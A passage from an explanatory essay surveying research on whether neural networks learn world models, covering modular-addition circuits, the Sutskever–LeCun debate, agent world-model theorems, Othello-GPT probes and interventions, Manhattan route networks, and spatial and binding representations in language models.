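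Even a perfect belief state needn't have recombinable parts. Suppose each token combines one symbol from each of ten independent even processes. A predictor could keep ten separate two-state memories, or one memory with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Both would predict equally well, but only the separate memories would let us change the memory for one process without affecting the others. Good prediction requires the predictor to make the right distinctions. Storing them separately is more practical when there are many, but good prediction doesn't require it.

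### A network that learned to add

In at least one case, researchers have worked out the whole method that a network learned from examples. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network turned each number into positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks that run at different speeds. On one circle, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is 2π/113 times a whole number k. A standard identity then gives the position of the sum without a list of sums:

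cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest, at 1, when c is right. On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high. If k is 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. But if k is 35, the same answer scores −0.99. Adding the scores from a few circles makes the right answer stand out.

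Nanda and colleagues identified this method by breaking the network's weights and activations into waves of different frequencies. A handful of frequencies accounted for nearly everything, and the activity of the units fitted the products in the formula. When they removed the key frequencies, the network's answers were ruined, while removing the others did no harm. So the network uses these positions on circles to get its answers.

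The same network also shows that a good training score can reveal little about what a network has learned. Early on, it memorised its training pairs and answered them almost perfectly, but it failed on the rest. It answered the rest correctly only after much more training. By then its score on the training pairs could hardly improve, but training also penalised large weights, and the circles needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. So prediction alone didn't produce the algorithm. Other algorithms were also possible, since Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that transformers of a slightly different design add by using the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle.

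### Does predicting text require understanding the world?

In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Sutskever used the example of a detective novel to defend his view of next-token prediction. On the last page, the detective is about to name the culprit. Sutskever argued that a model can predict the name only if it has followed the plot, the characters and the clues.

Predicting the even process as well as possible requires keeping track of whether the writer is halfway through a pair, which makes this argument attractive. But keeping track of this reduces the error only slightly. The best possible predictor has an average error of about 0.667 bits per symbol, just over 1% lower than the error of about 0.675 for a model that counts strings of ten symbols. Compared with a twenty-symbol window, the improvement is about 0.04%. Training might stop before a real network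 learns to make such a small improvement, or the network might use its capacity for other patterns that reduce the error more.

The culprit's name is one word in a novel of perhaps 100,000. A model could predict nearly all the words well without solving any crimes, and a heuristic such as "it's never the first suspect" would make its guesses about culprits better than chance. Sutskever's argument is strongest for a model that gets the last fraction of a percent right. Training moves a model toward that accuracy but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. A transformer also does only a fixed amount of computation per token, which may not be enough to solve the crime.

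The other difficulty would remain even with perfect prediction. Suppose a second writer draws numbered tickets instead of flipping coins. After each 0, the number on her ticket determines how many pairs of 1s she writes before the next 0. The number is zero with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on. Her strings have exactly the same probabilities as the first writer's, so no amount of text could show which of them wrote it. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same data. A perfect predictor has to capture which pasts lead to which futures, but it may not need to identify the process that produced them.

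Predictors that agree on the training data can disagree elsewhere. As Teoh and colleagues mention, Ptolemy's astronomy accurately predicted the positions of lights in the sky but implied that the Moon came twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others. Checking the Moon's apparent size would have revealed the mistake, but a score based only on positions would not. Likewise, the trained skull network, whose representation was fractured, produced the right picture and went wrong only when someone changed its weights.

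Sutskever could reply that the text used to train language models is far more varied than a string of 0s and 1s. It includes measurements of the Moon's size as well as its position, and reports of what happened when people intervened. Each new kind of data rules out some of the wrong models that fitted the rest. This reply makes it more plausible that a large language model learns something about what lies behind its text. But it concerns which solutions training is likely to find, and researchers can only check that by examining trained models.

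### What a capable agent must have learned

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to prove that some abilities require a world model. Their theorems concern agents, which choose actions, rather than systems that only predict. People often cite an older result, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, to claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the "model" in this theorem can be a rule that takes the same action in every situation.

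*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has to make good decisions after someone changes how its environment works. For example, low barometer readings and storms go together, so an agent can predict storms from the barometer. But if somebody pins the needle at "low", the reading no longer predicts storms. An agent that is told about such changes and still decides well must treat the reading as an effect of the weather, not its cause. Records of readings and storms don't show which causes which, because the same correlations fit both directions.

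The proof finds what the agent must have learned by offering it mixtures of changes and noting where its decision flips. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a lamp in another room is on. The switch has a loose wire, so turning it on lights the lamp with some unknown probability p, which is less than 1/2. The agent hears that someone has turned on the switch with probability q and has otherwise lit the lamp directly. The lamp is on with probability qp + (1 − q), so an ideal agent stops guessing "on" when this falls below 1/2. The flip comes at

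q = 1 / (2(1 − p))

If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.625, p must be 0.2. Repeating this with the switch turned off would show whether the switch makes a difference to the lamp. Richens and Everitt combine many such tests to reconstruct the whole causal network of variables that affect how well the agent does. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is ideal, but it has small errors and may miss weak causal links if the agent is only nearly ideal.

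The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with every possible mixture of these local changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision must not affect those variables. The theorem also excludes some rare, finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt stress that it doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit both the weather moving the barometer and the reverse, the agent can't learn from them which is true without further assumptions.

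The later theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between such sequences, and the depth n is the number of steps. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

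Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent gets an either-or goal. It can press a green button and then pull the lever 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most r times. Or it can press a red button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than r times. An ideal agent presses red when r is 20 and green when r is 40, and it switches from red to green at r = 30. Someone who watches only which button it presses can work out that the lever works about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every action in every state yields an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

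|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.3, an ideal agent and goals of depth 101, the bound is about 0.065. At depth 10,001, it is about 0.0065. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at that depth, the bound is about 0.02. Longer goals therefore require more accurate knowledge. Richens and colleagues also prove that goals concerning only the next state require no such knowledge. If the agent only has to open the door in one move, it needs to know that the lever is more likely to work than anything else, but not how likely it is to work.

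They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The guarantee didn't apply to their trained agents, because the agents failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Later papers have removed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and can't see the full state. The proof requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as possible, and its choices would reveal nothing about the lever. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the assumption of good performance on every goal with good performance on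 average. It also proves a result about memory that resembles the one about causal states. If the best bets after two different pasts are opposite, and neither bet is close to a coin toss, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two pasts must lose on at least one of them.

### Does the model have parts?

These theorems show that an outside observer could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. So by the definition used here, the theorems don't establish that the agent has a representation, let alone a decomposable one.

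A table that lists the right button for each question could pass the test. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities to find. With 100 values of r for each, the proof requires about 200,000 either-or questions. Someone could reconstruct the environment from the table, but no part of the table would stand for the lever, just as no part of the enormous tide table stands for the Moon.

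The number of possible goals is a better reason to expect something other than a table. Cifuentes notes that this number grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical system could store a separate answer for each goal. An agent that could achieve them all would have to work out its answers from something more compact, but the theorems don't establish what that would be.

The model that Richens and colleagues recover is a list of probabilities for moving from one whole state to another. A room with ten objects that can each be on or off has 1,024 states, and if one of the objects is a lamp, the list has no separate entry for it. If the lamp's wire loosens, many entries change. The earlier theorem recovers a causal network, which is much closer to a decomposable representation because it has a separate mechanism for each variable, so one can replace the lamp's mechanism and leave the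 rest in place. But the researcher puts the network together from the agent's decisions, and the agent might hold the same information in a form that doesn't separate the lamp from anything else.

Nayebi's results show especially clearly that agents can store the same information without dividing it into the same parts. He proves that if two agents perform almost perfectly and keep no unnecessary distinctions, one can translate either agent's memory into the other's. Suppose both must remember whether a door is open and whether a lamp is on. One agent could use separate units for the door and the lamp. The other could number the four combinations in an arbitrary order and store the number. One can translate perfectly between the two memories, but only the first lets one change the lamp's record from on to off without knowing whether the door is open. Nayebi also derives what he calls informational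 modularity, but this means only that an agent tested on several kinds of task must keep the distinctions each kind requires, not necessarily in separate places.

Some knowledge can't be recovered even in principle. Suppose each of two levers opens a door half the time. Someone pulls the left lever and the door opens. Would the right one have opened it too? The probabilities for each lever alone can't settle this, because they would be the same whether the levers work on the same occasions or on opposite ones. Nayebi shows that an agent can be perfect at all the test goals without knowing the answer. So these theorems cover questions about what an untried action would do, but not questions about what would have happened this time if someone had acted differently.

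Cifuentes also points out that the theorem holds even if the agent can't tell any of the states apart, because the goals are about the real states and not about what the agent observes. Such an agent still has to choose the right button, which requires information about the lever. It can then succeed by acting at random, since it will eventually pull the lever often enough. The agent "can achieve a goal without knowing it", and few people would say that it understands the room.

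### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, reaches the opposite conclusion to Sutskever about language models. He thinks intelligent behaviour needs a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, and that autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time from what came before, are the wrong kind of system to have one. In his view, text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things. He also argues that a world model should predict in an abstract representation, where it can ignore unpredictable details, and that an agent should use it to compare plans before acting.

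His best-known argument is about errors. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back, then an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of taking an answer off course, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of staying on course throughout. The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. Models can notice a mistake and correct it. If an answer that has gone off course has a 20% chance of returning with each new token, it will be off course only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%, of the time. Errors also aren't spread evenly, because most tokens in a sentence are easy and a few matter a great deal. The argument is most worrying for tasks such as long proofs, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin everything after it.

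The claim that autoregressive models can't have world models in principle is much harder to defend. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Producing one token at a time therefore doesn't limit which texts a system can produce or how it works out the probabilities. The two-state machine for the even process, for example, can produce strings one symbol at a time and contains an exact model of how the writer moves between states.

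LeCun's case is stronger as a claim about training. Next-token prediction doesn't require a transformer to form a compact world model, and Teoh and colleagues got better results by training theirs to predict its own next state, which is similar to what LeCun recommends. But their transformer has the ordinary architecture and still produces one token at a time. If their results hold up, they suggest that much of what LeCun considers missing could be added by changing what the network has to predict during training. Richens and colleagues also see a case for designing agents with explicit world models, arguing that if a general agent can't avoid learning a model of its environment, one might as well tackle that problem directly.

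## World models: definitions, tests and small trained networks

Researchers use the term "world model" for quite different things, so whether prediction gives a network one depends partly on the definition. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects several. One requires only "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world". Another requires representations that preserve as much of the world's causal structure as the agent needs for its tasks. In reinforcement learning, a world model is usually a network that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state.

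A taxi driver might carry any of five things in her head, and people have called most of them world models:

| What the driver has | A question it answers |
|---|---|
| A record of the current state | Which corner am I at? |
| A rule for how states change | If I turn left here, which corner comes next? |
| A simulator, which applies the rule again and again | Where would left, right, left take me? |
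| A causal model, with parts she can change one at a time | How would I get home if this bridge were closed? |
| A collection of heuristics | What do drivers usually do here? |

To try out alternatives as Craik described, she has to know where she is and where each turn would take her, and be able to follow several turns in her head before making any. She needs a causal model only if one of the alternatives changes how the city works, as closing a bridge does. Heuristics can suggest a good turn, but they don't let her compare two routes that nobody has driven unless together they amount to a rule for how states change.

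Mitchell's essay also describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT, who uses the solar system as his example. A look-up table holds answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both. A simulation that includes gravity can also show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier, which an orrery can't.

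### Two definitions that researchers can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that concerns a network's internal activity. A network contains a world model if

g(z) = φ(w)

Here w is the state of the world and z is the network's activation vector when it observes that state. The function φ turns w into a simplified description, such as the corner where a taxi is, and g computes the same description from z. Both functions have to be simple. Otherwise g could compute the description even if the network hadn't, or someone could tailor φ to whatever the network happened to contain.

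Requiring the function to be simple still leaves many trivial cases. Suppose a network receives the position of a pendulum at many moments, and a linear probe can read the pendulum's speed from the network's activity. The speed is roughly the latest position minus the one before, divided by the time between them, so a linear probe could also read it from the raw input. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model learned only if no equally simple function can read it from the input. They call it emergent if no simple function can read it from the output either, because a network trained to report speeds will contain speeds anyway.

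A causal world model also affects what the network does. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity showed whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote favourable text when they held this unit at a high value and unfavourable text when they held it at a low one. The unit is a very small model of the reviewer that the network uses, though it doesn't determine the next character.

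This definition covers only a record of the current state. Li and colleagues deliberately left out the effects of actions, so a network could meet all their conditions and still be unable to simulate what an action would do.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, define success by behaviour instead. They count a network as having recovered a world if, after every possible history, it can produce exactly the sequences the world allows. A look-up table of every game of noughts and crosses would meet this definition but fail the other one, and Li and colleagues use this kind of table to argue that perfect prediction doesn't prove there is a model. Conversely, a network could keep a readable record of the board, use it, and still make too many illegal moves to meet Vafa and colleagues' definition.

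### Four tests

Researchers have four main ways to look for a world model. A pass generally means more the further down the list it is:

1. They train a probe to read the state of the world from the network's activity.
2. They change that state inside the network and check whether the output changes to match.
3. They check that the network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state, and differently when they don't.
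4. They give the network a new task in the same world.

The order isn't strict. Comparing histories tests only behaviour, so an enormous look-up table could pass that test without having any internal representation that an experimenter could change. Passing several tests is therefore much more convincing evidence of a world model than passing a single hard test.

The comparison of histories comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. Suppose one taxi goes a block east and then a block north, while another goes north and then east. They arrive at the same corner, and from there the same sequences of turns are legal for both. According to the theorem, two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one but not the other. The causal states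 of computational mechanics are based on the same idea, but they group histories by the probabilities of what follows rather than by what is legal.

Finding that continuation sometimes requires looking many moves ahead. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Suppose the columns are 1,000 discs high, and a program picks columns at random without keeping track of anything. Each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. No column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3% of positions, so any move the program makes there is legal. One could catch the program by comparing a position with 997 discs in the third column to one with 998. The next two discs dropped in that column are legal in both positions, but a third is legal only in the first.

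### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't include these changes, so anyone who wants to know which moves are legal has to work out the current state of the board.

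Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on lists of chess moves. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy and behaved as if it were tracking the board, but they didn't examine how it represented the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did examine internal representations, using the simpler game of Othello. They trained one eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 tournament games. Each of the 60 squares that players can fill was a token, and the input didn't indicate which squares were next to each other.

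The network trained on random games had an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on tournament games and 93% for an untrained network. Memorizing games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games, from training.

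Linear probes for the colour of each square had errors above 20%. Probes with an extra layer had an error of 1.7% on the network trained on random games. The extra layer lets a probe do some computing of its own, but the same kind of probe had an error of about 25% on an untrained network, so Othello-GPT must have done most of the computing.

The interventions are the best part of the study. Suppose Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If someone changes the network's record of D5 back to white, the legal moves for White become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. The network can't have seen this position in training, because every legal move must trap a disc and Black's disc on C5 hasn't trapped any.

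Li and colleagues made 1,000 interventions that produced positions no legal game could reach, and 1,000 that produced reachable ones. They counted an error for each move that the network wrongly included or left out, judged by the altered board. The interventions reduced the average from about 2.6 errors per case in both sets to 0.12 for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. So Othello-GPT has a record of the board, and its choice of moves depends on that record even on boards unlike any in its training.

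The edit had to be repeated in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original disc using other information about the game that the edit hadn't changed. The board inside Othello-GPT is therefore more like something that each layer helps to rebuild than a single diagram.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT mainly records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour, which the earlier linear probes had tested for. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right about 99.6% of squares, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" was right about 75%.

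This big difference arises because a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. One number can represent whose disc it is, with +1 for the player to move and −1 for the opponent, and another can represent whose turn it is, with +1 for Black and −1 for White. A disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1, and no weighted sum of them determines the sign of that product. A researcher with only the first probe would have underestimated how much information the network contained.

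Linear directions also make the interventions much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activation vector in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more complicated earlier method. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors. Because individual squares can be changed without changing the others, the board representation is decomposable in the sense used here.

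*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports accuracy of up to 99% in linking the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and strong similarities between the features that different models learned. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network. These results are mainly evidence that the representation exists, while the interventions are better evidence that a network uses it.

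Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the two original networks treated different openings alike when they led to the same board. The network trained on random games did so in 98% of cases, and the one trained on tournament games in 0%. The researchers also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones. With one move in ten replaced, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, and the one trained on tournament games only 5%.

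They argue that older tests had made the two networks look similar. This slightly understates what those tests found, since they had already shown more illegal moves and less accurate probes in the tournament network. But a probe that read about 90% of squares correctly gave no indication that a single unexpected move would so often ruin the game.

### Directions in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment uses a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated three sets of routes between them: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each network received a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and learned to predict the next direction.

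| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current corner | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Treats histories that lead to the same state alike | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Finds continuations that tell two states apart | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Completes a valid route | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| The same, with 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
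| The same, with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route for 97% of trips it had never seen. But replacing one turn in a hundred with another legal turn made it fail on almost a third of trips. Its training routes averaged roughly 38 turns, so only about a third of trips would have included a replaced turn. It seems that a single replaced turn was usually enough to make the network fail.

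No streets were closed in this test, although Quanta Magazine described it as blocking 1% of them. The network failed at the easier task of recovering from a wrong turn, which requires knowing only where you are and how the streets connect. Planning around a closed street is harder because it requires a causal model.

To see what the networks had learned, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from 6,400 of each network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a nonexistent street only when a route required one. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers above other streets. When they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the recovered map was much closer to the real one, so the network's map wasn't just an accurate one with random errors.

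### Is the comparison of histories fair?

The scores for treating histories alike are so low partly because the test is strict. For each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the network allowed after one history. The network failed if it gave any turn in these continuations a probability of 1% or less after the other history. If the continuations averaged 25 turns, the network would have 750 chances to fail, and one that misjudged one turn in a thousand, independently, would pass only 47% of the time. The random-walk network may therefore have a fairly good map despite scoring 50%, which would also explain why it coped so well with replaced turns.

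A perfect predictor might also fail these tests for good reasons. In the data with imitation traffic, a driver's earlier turns can reveal which streets are slow, so two drivers at the same corner with the same destination may in fact be likely to turn different ways. Tournament games of Othello raise the same problem, since the opening is evidence of how the players are likely to continue. A network that has only seen shortest routes should give a legal but wasteful turn a very low probability, which the test for telling states apart counts as an error.

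These objections make the low scores weaker evidence about the networks trained on shortest routes or tournaments. They don't explain the failures after a turn was replaced, because there the networks made illegal moves or never reached the destination.

Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It was consistent for only 21% of the states tested. This evidence is old, from a 2023 model, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to networks trained only on street directions.

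### From orbits to forces

Replacing a turn changes the task only slightly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues tried a larger change, closer to what scientists do. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to do this well. They then trained it a little more to predict the force on a planet in the same systems.

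Under Newton's law, doubling a planet's distance from its star cuts the gravitational pull to a quarter, and this rule holds in every solar system. A network that used the rule to predict orbits should need very few examples to learn to output the force. The tested network didn't learn to do this correctly, since the formula that best fitted its outputs wasn't Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems.

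This counts against the idea that accurate prediction automatically leads to the underlying law, but it doesn't show that the network had no model at all. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows only Kepler's laws can still predict where Mars will be next year. The network might have learned something comparable to Kepler's laws, or it might have extended each curve with local heuristics.

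They ran related tests on Othello and on lattices, in which a marker steps back and forth along a line of positions. Networks did comparatively well on short lines. In Othello, they tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, as if they had learned just enough about the board to list those moves. One would expect this from training that rewards only predicting the next move.

### A bag of heuristics

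The rival view is that these networks contain a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that do not form a consistent whole. Quanta Magazine applies this description to Othello networks too. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argues that the network computes the board state using many independent rules, each covering a small region.

One such rule might be "if Black has just played C5, D5 was white and E5 is black, then D5 is now black". A programmer would write a single rule for every square and all eight directions, but a network could separately learn hundreds of specialised versions. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, its knowledge of how discs change colour would then be fractured, though its record of the board wouldn't be.

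I don't think this makes the board any less real. Othello's rule is local, so any method of working out the board has to apply local rules. Othello-GPT also has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't replay a game one move per layer and has to apply many rules at once to the whole list of moves. The rules would count against a world model if they produced moves without using the board, or if they contradicted each other. In the network trained on random games, the interventions show that the rules' results combine into a board that affects the moves, and the comparison of histories shows that the rules rarely conflict.

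The network sometimes seems to bypass its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues read off the board and the predicted moves at each layer, and found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Late in the game most squares are full, and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut might be enough. Yet changing the internal board in late positions still changed the moves as expected, with only 0.11 errors per case, so the network apparently uses both the board and a shortcut. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on definitions, accept such a mixture and treat the board as a partial explanation of what the network does.

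Othello-GPT has a good record of the current board, but nobody has shown that it can simulate alternatives. To do that, it would need to work out the next board from a board and an imagined move, and then repeat the process. The closest thing Nanda and colleagues found is a record of which discs have just changed colour. Altering this record also changed the predicted moves, though less reliably than altering the record of the board. But the network receives a fresh list of moves each time, and can work out the board from that list rather than from the previous board.

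Changing the rules would show whether the network's knowledge of the game is fractured. If discs no longer changed colour along diagonals, a network with a separate rule for each region of the board might correct its predictions in some regions but not others.

### Training networks to be consistent

If next-token prediction doesn't reward a consistent map, adding another training objective might help. Teoh and colleagues trained a transformer on the Manhattan random walks to predict its own next top-layer vector as well as the next token. Among histories that led to the same state, the share that the transformer treated alike rose from 65% to 71%. With 75% of turns replaced, it completed 95% of routes instead of 85%. Its vectors became more compact, effectively using about 53 independent directions instead of 160. The map that Teoh and colleagues recovered from its routes had only scattered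 false streets.

These gains are real but modest. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on the same kind of routes scored 50% and 74%, and the ordinary transformer in this study already did better. Teoh and colleagues trained on the data for six passes instead of one, which may have helped about as much as the new method.

The method made a bigger difference in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 can make 24, since (90 × 8) ÷ (50 − 20) = 24. The ordinary transformer solved 33% of these puzzles, and the one that predicted a single step of its own activity solved 55%. On ordinary text the benefit almost disappeared. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and the method raised the average score on multiple-choice tests from 58.8% to 59.2% at best, while making next-token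 prediction slightly worse.

A simpler approach, multi-token prediction, trains a network to predict several tokens ahead. It did as well as Teoh and colleagues' method with replaced turns, but it didn't make the network treat histories more consistently. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, argue that it draws together the internal states of histories that have the same future, which is usually desirable. But they also found a side effect, which they demonstrate with two routes:

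A → C → E and B → D → E

They trained a tiny linear network on these routes. When it predicted only the next place, it learned that A leads to C. When it also predicted two places ahead, it began to favour D after A as well, although no route goes from A to D. Both C and D lead to E, so training the network to get from A to E also strengthened the invalid path through D. In larger networks that learned to find paths through random graphs, predicting four tokens ahead made one kind of illegal shortcut about four times as likely, though its probability was still only about 1 in 10,000.

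To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues also train the network's prediction of a later step to match the activation vector it has after reading the correct steps in between. The idea is close to Teoh and colleagues', and it reduced the illegal shortcuts by about 40%. For Manhattan, they trained on the shortest routes, which leave an ordinary network much less consistent than random walks do. Predicting eight tokens ahead with this correction raised the share of histories treated alike from 11% to 14%, and the share of routes that were valid with 1% of turns replaced from 69% to 73%. A probe could now find the current corner 97% of the time. But drawing similar histories together can also blur histories that should stay separate, and the network became worse at telling different states apart, with precision falling from 0.36 to 0.29.

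So far, the choice of training data has made much more difference than the choice of method. No network trained on shortest routes has come close to the ordinary ones trained on random walks, and the two Othello networks differ in the same direction. The random data sets were also far larger, but size can't be the whole explanation. The network trained on routes with imitation traffic was trained on about 14 times as many tokens as the one trained on plain shortest routes, yet it handled replaced turns no better. Random walks also include wrong turns and the moves that can follow them, which a network trained only on efficient routes never has to predict.

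## What has been found inside large language models

Othello-GPT's board has 60 squares to fill, so researchers knew which facts to look for inside the network. Nobody has a full list of the facts to look for in a large language model, because it learns from text about almost everything. Researchers therefore study one kind of content at a time, such as the positions of objects or the colours that go with shapes. In the best cases, they can find the parts separately, replace one and see the answer change as expected, and show that the model depends on that part when it runs normally.

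### Where things are

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read historical dates and the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of language models. The models evidently contained rough maps and timelines, but probes alone can't show whether the models used them.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied the relative positions of objects in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave a Llama model with 3 billion weights sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of a world model by itself, because the sentence contains the word "above", and an equally simple rule could extract the relation from the input. A representation like that wouldn't count as a learned world model under the definition that Li,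 Viégas and Wattenberg proposed.

It is more interesting to ask whether the relations combine. If the model stores "above" and "left" as separate directions, its vector for an object that is diagonally above and to the left should point the same way as their sum:

v(above and left) ≈ v(above) + v(left)

Tehenan and colleagues compared the sum with the diagonal's vector by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the model's full activation space the cosine was 0.41, so the sum accounts for only about a sixth of the squared length of the diagonal's vector (0.41² ≈ 0.17). When they kept only the few directions along which the relations differed most, the cosine rose to 0.9999.

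The discarded part may concern the wording of the sentence, in which case ignoring it is right. But vectors are also more likely to point in similar directions in a plane than in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Tehenan and colleagues added "in front" and "behind", which require a third dimension, the angles between the sums and the actual diagonals ranged from 4° to 34°, so the relations combine only roughly.

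To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one to its activity just before it answered, then checked whether the answer placed the object in that direction. This worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", 79% of the time for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several tokens. That doesn't explain why steering worked far less often for "behind", which is a single word.

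The successes are also ambiguous, because adding the "left" direction right before the answer might only make the model more likely to produce the word "left". A more convincing test would be to move the cup and then ask about a book that another sentence places relative to the cup. If the book moved too, the model would be using something like a map.

### Which colour goes with which shape

A model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to remember which colour goes with which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this by adding a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to both members of a pair:

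green + b₁, square + b₁, blue + b₂, circle + b₂

To answer a question about the circle's colour, the model must find the colour whose tag matches the circle's. Swapping only the tags on the two colours should therefore make the model answer that the square is blue and the circle is green. Feng and Steinhardt used interventions to show that the models' activity encodes the pairing this way. They observed the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families.

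Unlike Smolensky's tensor product, this method only adds vectors. Addition would lose the pairing if the model summed everything into one vector, but a transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the text, so it can compare the tags one by one.

Feng and Steinhardt found that binding vectors vary continuously, and that the closer two of them are, the less well the model can tell them apart. A model could therefore confuse two pairs because their binding vectors were too close. So binding vectors aren't quite symbols, since two symbols are either the same or different.

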